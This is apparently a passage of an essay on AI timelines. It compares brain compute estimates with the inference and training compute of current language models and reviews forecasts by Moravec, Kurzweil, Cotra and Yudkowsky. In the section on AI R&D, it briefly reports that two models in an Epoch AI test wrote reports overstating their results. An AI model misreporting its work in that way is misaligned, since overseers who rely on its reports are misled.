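AI systems now match or beat human experts at many tasks without copying a brain neuron by neuron, so a machine does not need to reproduce what neurons do to perform those tasks. The computation these systems use shows how far the brain-based estimate is from what a machine needs.

### The cost of writing one token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. For every token, each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from a research group that tracks the growth of AI, uses this rule and adds a term for attention, the step in which a model compares the current token with earlier ones:

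FLOP per token = 2 × active parameters + 2 × (k + v) × earlier tokens × heads × layers

Each layer makes several comparisons in parallel, and each of these is called a head. k is how many numbers a head uses to measure whether an earlier token is relevant, and v is how many it uses to copy information from that token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many small networks and send each token through a few of them, so only active parameters count.

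Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026, is a good test case because its size is public. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as an existing model, Kimi K3, with more training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives that model 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, from a company that tests AI models, K3.1 Pro writes 77 tokens per second. Leaving out attention, the sum is:

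2 × 104 billion × 77 = 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s

That is about a sixtieth of 10^15.

Attention adds little computation unless the text is long. In 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers, a method called Kimi Delta Attention replaces the growing record of earlier tokens with a fixed-size memory. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on another model that uses the method, the layer looks up what its memory already holds for each new token, compares that with the new information and writes in only the difference, while old information fades.

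The other 24 layers attend to every earlier token. Suppose each has 100 heads and k + v is 1,000, which is a guess and probably high. Each earlier token then adds 4.8 million FLOP. After 10,000 tokens, attention increases the computation per token by about a quarter. After a million tokens, the model's limit, it takes over 20 times as much computation as the parameters do. The true figure is probably lower, because K3.1 Pro replaces some of these layers with ones that attend to only a selection of earlier tokens (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

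A model uses about as much computation to process an input token as to generate an output token, and its input is often far longer than its output. The table uses two of Epoch AI's examples: ordinary requests, with eight input tokens per output token, and long sessions by AI agents, with 128 input tokens per output token.

| What K3.1 Pro is doing | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Writing, counting active parameters only | 1.6 × 10^13 |
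| Writing, with 10,000 earlier tokens | 2 × 10^13 |
| Writing, with a million earlier tokens | 4 × 10^14 |
| Reading 8 new tokens for each one written | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| Reading 128 new tokens for each one written | 2 × 10^15 |

Only the last row exceeds 10^15, and it requires reading about 10,000 tokens a second, which no person could do. Providers also store the results of earlier reading, so when an agent adds a few lines to a long session, the system doesn't have to process the whole session again.

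People speak at roughly three tokens a second. At that pace K3.1 Pro would need about 6 × 10^11 FLOP/s, but this understates the computation behind an answer, because the model writes out long stretches of reasoning first. It used 150 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis's set of tests, compared with 87 million for the median model.

Generating text takes a fifth of the arithmetic that Byrnes's gaming card can do, but the card couldn't run the model. Even at half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 TB, the memory of about 60 such cards. To write 77 tokens a second, the card would also have to read 52 GB of active parameters 77 times a second, four times as fast as its memory allows. So Cannell was right that memory traffic is a serious limit, at least for this kind of AI. Companies get around this limit by serving many people at once. Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 Nvidia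 chips running Kimi K2.6, an earlier and smaller model, can serve about 870 users before arithmetic becomes the limit instead of memory.

### Models of unknown size

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so any figure for them is a guess. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters, down from his earlier guess of 650 billion. A model with 450 billion would need 9 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s to write at K3.1 Pro's speed.

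A model would need about 6.5 trillion active parameters to use 10^15 FLOP/s at that speed, over 60 times as many as K3.1 Pro has. A closed model could be that large, but serving it would be very expensive. The leading models therefore probably use less computation to generate text than Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, though at least 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of his range.

### What these systems can and can't do

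Comparing the computation of AI systems with that of a brain is useful only if the systems perform well. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Moonshot AI reports scores of 65.7% for its Kimi K3.1 Pro, 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026) writes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had previously scored so well against the leading closed ones. K3.1 Pro does less well on a ranking based on how real users respond to AI agents. 问舟 reports that it came 13th overall and first among open-weight models.

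The clearest evidence of abilities beyond those of most experts comes from closed models. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that both models broke into a hardened simulated company network without help in every run they completed. These models can also write software that would take a skilled person a day or more, well beyond the hour of programming in Carlsmith's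 example.

AI systems have recently failed at a task closer to invention. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models hadn't seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence about AI's ability to invent.

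These systems are at human level in programming, much of mathematics and some kinds of hacking, but not yet in every part of research. The failure doesn't show that they need more computation per second, because they may instead lack a way to learn from their own experiments, which extra computation wouldn't supply. The people who invented the method had years of practice in the field.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

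An AI achievement can take far more computation than running one model. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

10,000 × 88 hours = 880,000 hours, or about 100 years

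The agents' hours would add up to 440 years of a mathematician's time, at 2,000 working hours a year. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a mathematician's, since an agent writes much faster, spends part of its time waiting for programs to finish, and may repeat what another agent has already tried.

OpenAI hasn't said how much computation the agents used. If each one ran continuously at K3.1 Pro's rate, together they used 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is 160 times Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for one brain. Over 88 hours that comes to 5 × 10^22 FLOP, whereas a brain would use 3 × 10^24 FLOP in a century. The agents' figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because OpenAI's model may be much larger than K3.1 Pro.

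The proof is therefore poor evidence that a single machine with less computation than a brain can do mathematics at this level. But human mathematicians don't work alone either, and they had been studying these equations since the 19th century. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician with unpublished work on the problem, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of that work. OpenAI denies having seen it. If Buckmaster is right, people did some of the thinking behind the proof.

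The most important practical difference between these systems and a person is that many copies of a system can run at once. Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia Blackwell chips in use at the end of 2025 could together generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text each request contains. That is enough to run 6.5 million to 260 million copies at 77 tokens per second each. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives a later upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models.

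### Thirty years of a brain and one training run

A brain that uses 10^15 FLOP/s for 30 years performs about 10^24 FLOP. This is the closest human equivalent to training a model, though it leaves out whatever evolution had already built into the newborn's brain.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. Running the model takes 2, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes another 4. *Kimi K2* (2025), by Moonshot AI's Kimi Team, describes a model with 32 billion active parameters that learned from 15.5 trillion tokens, so the main stage of its training took:

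6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

| What was learning | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s for 30 years | 10^24 |
| Kimi K2, main stage of training | 3 × 10^24 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10^26 |
| Grok 4, from xAI | about 5 × 10^26 (estimate) |

The Claude figure comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who disclosed it on 4 December 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation Claude takes to train. Some of the models under the 10^26 FLOPs limit were the most capable of their time, and several used considerably less computation than the limit. According to backslashN, the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Nesov notes that the statement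 covers only "most" models, and suspects that Anthropic's largest ones exceeded 10^26.

Grok 4's training run is the largest that Epoch AI knows of, at about 500 times the 30-year brain figure. Epoch AI's figures for closed models can be very rough. For example, it labels its figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 "speculative".

If Carlsmith's best guess is right, training an AI system takes between a few times and a few hundred times as much computation as a brain does in 30 years. If the brain instead needs 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of his range, its 30-year total is 10^26 FLOP, and most Claude models used less than that in training.

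People and AI models differ much more in how much language they learn from. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 30 years, and Kimi K2 was trained on around 50,000 times as much text. This comparison exaggerates the difference because people also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, but nobody has trained a model that writes well using anything close to the amount of language a child hears.

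### Why a learner may need to be larger

Gwern suggests that a brain might need more neurons to learn a skill than to use it, and there is a well-studied parallel in AI. Training changes each parameter slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. In a network that is only just large enough, nearly every parameter is already in use, so a change that helps with one problem tends to worsen the answer to another. A network with parameters to spare, which researchers call overparameterised, has many settings that would work, and small changes are more likely to lead to one of them.

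Much of a network is unnecessary after training. Frankle and Carbin (2019), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained small image-recognition networks, deleted 80 to 90% of the connections and found that the remainder could learn the task just as well if they reset it to its original starting values. When they gave it new random values, it learned worse. So the large network had been useful partly because it contained many possible small networks, one of which happened to have good starting values. Large language models can also lose many of their connections. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, removed up to 60% of the parameters of two models with about 175 billion each, and the models predicted text almost as well as before.

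In distillation, engineers train a small model to imitate a large one. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) tested whether a small model could learn as well without a large one to imitate. The company trained a model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, and it scored 47% on a hard American mathematics competition. Another copy, trained on solutions written by R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, scored 73%. Both copies had 32 billion parameters, so that was enough to hold the better skill. More practice might have closed some of the gap, but the copy trained by reinforcement learning hadn't reached that skill after more than 10,000 training steps.

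Companies now rely on training smaller models with the help of larger ones. Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.8 learned partly from a larger Anthropic model, Mythos 5, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. Epoch AI expects smaller and cheaper models to keep catching up quickly with the best existing ones. Mixtures of experts save computation by using only some of a model's parameters for each token. K3.1 Pro, for example, uses under 4% of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one token.

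Brains can't use distillation in the same way. A teacher can explain long division but can't show a pupil what millions of synapses did at each step, so every child has to find a workable set of connections for itself. The child also has little experience to learn from relative to its number of synapses. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton observed in 2014 that a person has about 10^14 synapses and lives for about 10^9 seconds, which is around 100,000 synapses for each second of life. Kimi K2, by contrast, was trained on 15 tokens of text for every parameter.

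This suggests that brains are large partly because they must learn quickly from few examples, and that a smaller brain could run the skills an adult has already learned. Children's brains do prune synapses. The neurologist Peter Huttenlocher reported in 1979 that synapse density in the frontal cortex peaks at one to two years of age, about 50% above the adult average, and falls until about age 16. But adults keep most of their synapses, perhaps because they keep learning. The girl who grew up without a left hemisphere learned language and arithmetic with about half the usual number of neurons, which is evidence against any claim that learning needs the full number.

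A forecast based only on the computation needed to run a distilled model may be too low. An AI that has to learn a new job from a few weeks' experience may need the spare capacity that distillation removes.

### Alexander's question about neuron count

In *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepts that intelligence tends to rise with neuron count across species, and probably among people, but asks why extra neurons should help at all with the puzzles in an IQ test. A typical test item involves completing a pattern of shapes within a minute, which hardly depends on the additional facts that more neurons might store.

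Alexander rejects two easy explanations of why a bigger brain would be better at pattern puzzles. One is that it might have a bigger region for recognising patterns, but that doesn't explain why a bigger region is better. The other is that it might store more old patterns to compare with the new one. If so, someone who had practised thousands of these puzzles should beat a genius who had seen none, but Alexander thinks the genius would still win.

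His preferred answer is superposition. A network usually represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several, and the concepts interfere with each other. With two neurons and three concepts, the best arrangement is to place the concepts' directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Fully activating one concept then gives a reading of −0.5 for each of the other two, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5.

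More neurons reduce the interference. If concepts have random directions among *n* neurons, activating one typically disturbs the reading of another by about 1/√*n*. With *m* concepts active at once, the disturbances add up to about √(*m*/*n*):

- 25 concepts active among 100 neurons: √(25/100) = 0.5
- 25 concepts active among 10,000 neurons: √(25/10,000) = 0.05

The smaller network barely distinguishes active concepts from inactive ones, while the larger one can represent all 25 clearly at once. Alexander suggests that solving a puzzle means searching many possibilities before the representation of the problem becomes too noisy to use, and that a brain with less overlap has longer to search.

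A friend he quotes argues that having more neurons than necessary speeds up learning. The argument relies on overcompleteness, a signal-processing term for having more building blocks than the minimum needed to represent something. Many combinations then work, so a learner finds one sooner. If a brain has barely enough neurons, the right guess overlaps with wrong ones and is hard to pick out. This is close to the engineers' account of overparameterisation, and it fits the finding that pigeons can learn many of the same tasks as monkeys but need more training.

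Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them comes almost entirely from artificial networks. The friend calls the part about brains speculative, and Alexander knows of no study that has checked whether people with higher IQs have more neurons. He also treats an AI's parameters as roughly equivalent to neurons, though they are closer to synapses. Neither explanation gives a minimum number of neurons for human-level intelligence. Interference falls smoothly as neurons increase, so the argument doesn't show that such intelligence becomes possible at 16 billion. It also predicts that pilot whales should be very good at something, because they have so many neurons.

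### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

People have used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive since at least the 1980s. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 calculations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. By 1998, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, his estimate was 10^14, and he expected cheap machines to have the necessary power in the 2020s.

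He was right about the hardware. In 2010 the fastest supercomputer ran at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 250 times his first figure, and the RTX 4090, released in 2022 for $1,600, could run at 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. But AI in 2010 couldn't reliably detect a cat in a photograph, so the earlier date would have been badly wrong as a forecast of intelligence.

Moravec's forecast looks much better for the 2020s, when machines did become expert at many intellectual tasks. This was partly luck, because he estimated the computation needed to run a mind, and the abilities arrived when companies could afford 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP of training in huge data centres, which his method didn't estimate. He also got the order wrong, since computers were proving theorems before robots could tidy a house. In *Robot* (1999), he had expected robots to reach the level of a lizard, then a mouse, then a monkey, and to reason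 like people around 2040.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, assumed that matching the brain would take 10^16 calculations per second, and expected that much computation to cost $1,000 by about 2020. The RTX 4090, released in 2022, still fell short by a factor of more than 100. Although this hardware forecast was wrong, the date he based on it for human-level AI, 2029, could still prove right, and it looks far more reasonable now than it did to most experts when he proposed it.

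### Cotra's anchors

*Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the computation needed for training, which was Moravec's main omission. It forecasts "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra assumed that running such AI would take about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's best guess, because she expected engineers' first designs to be less efficient than the brain.

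She then tried several biological comparisons, or anchors, for the computation needed for training. The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs while growing up. The evolution anchor starts from all the computation in all the nervous systems of our ancestors, about 10^41 FLOP. Between them are anchors based on training a hypothetical network as large as the brain, which mostly come to 10^30 FLOP or more. The amount depends on how long the network must run before its performance can be scored. Training takes relatively little computation if each run lasts a second, but can take millions of times more if each lasts months.

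Cotra assigned a probability to each of these anchors, added forecasts of cheaper hardware, better algorithms and higher spending, and estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved that date to about 2040, partly because she now thought training on short tasks was more likely to be enough. She also required less of AI to count it as transformative, reasoning that AI able to automate AI research would soon lead to the other capabilities.

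Some of the assumptions behind these two dates can already be checked, even though it is too early to judge the dates themselves. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, that this amount would double every two and a half years, and that someone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025. Together these assumptions imply a run of about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, which is very close to the estimate for Grok 4.

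Her weights on the anchors have held up less well. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5%, partly because 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2020 and nobody had built transformative AI. Systems trained with 10^24 to a few times 10^26 FLOP now prove famous conjectures and write most of the code at leading AI companies. They don't meet her original definition, but they do much more than the larger anchors would suggest for so little training. Her revision was in the right direction, and AI may be close to meeting the lower bar. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

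### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, uses the argument he made to Ngo against all forecasts of this kind. He thinks brains and AI programs use such different methods that equal computation doesn't mean equal results. He cites Moravec's predicted date of 2010 as an early failure of such forecasts. Cotra had allowed for better methods by assuming that the necessary computation would halve every two or three years. Yudkowsky thinks progress also comes from new kinds of method, which change the requirement in ways that can't be predicted from a smooth curve.

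Recent models provide considerable support for his view. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet didn't seem markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method. Kimi K2 was trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventh of the usual estimate for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, but it is far better at programming.

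Models can differ a great deal in ability after nearly identical early training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The models in these comparisons didn't use exactly equal computation, since reinforcement learning takes computation too. The companies also tested their models in different ways.

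But more computation has also been the most dependable way to make AI better. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, and that larger runs have consistently led to better performance. This growth was the main cause of the past six years' progress, so Yudkowsky's objection is not a reason to ignore computation altogether.

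Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against precise dates than against rough limits. Cotra's anchors ran from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, a range so wide that it can hardly identify a particular year. The low end turned out to be within a factor of a few hundred of the computation companies used to train systems with expert abilities. That could be a coincidence, and it is one success picked out afterwards from a wide range of guesses. Yudkowsky declined to name a year, so he has no forecast to compare with Cotra's.
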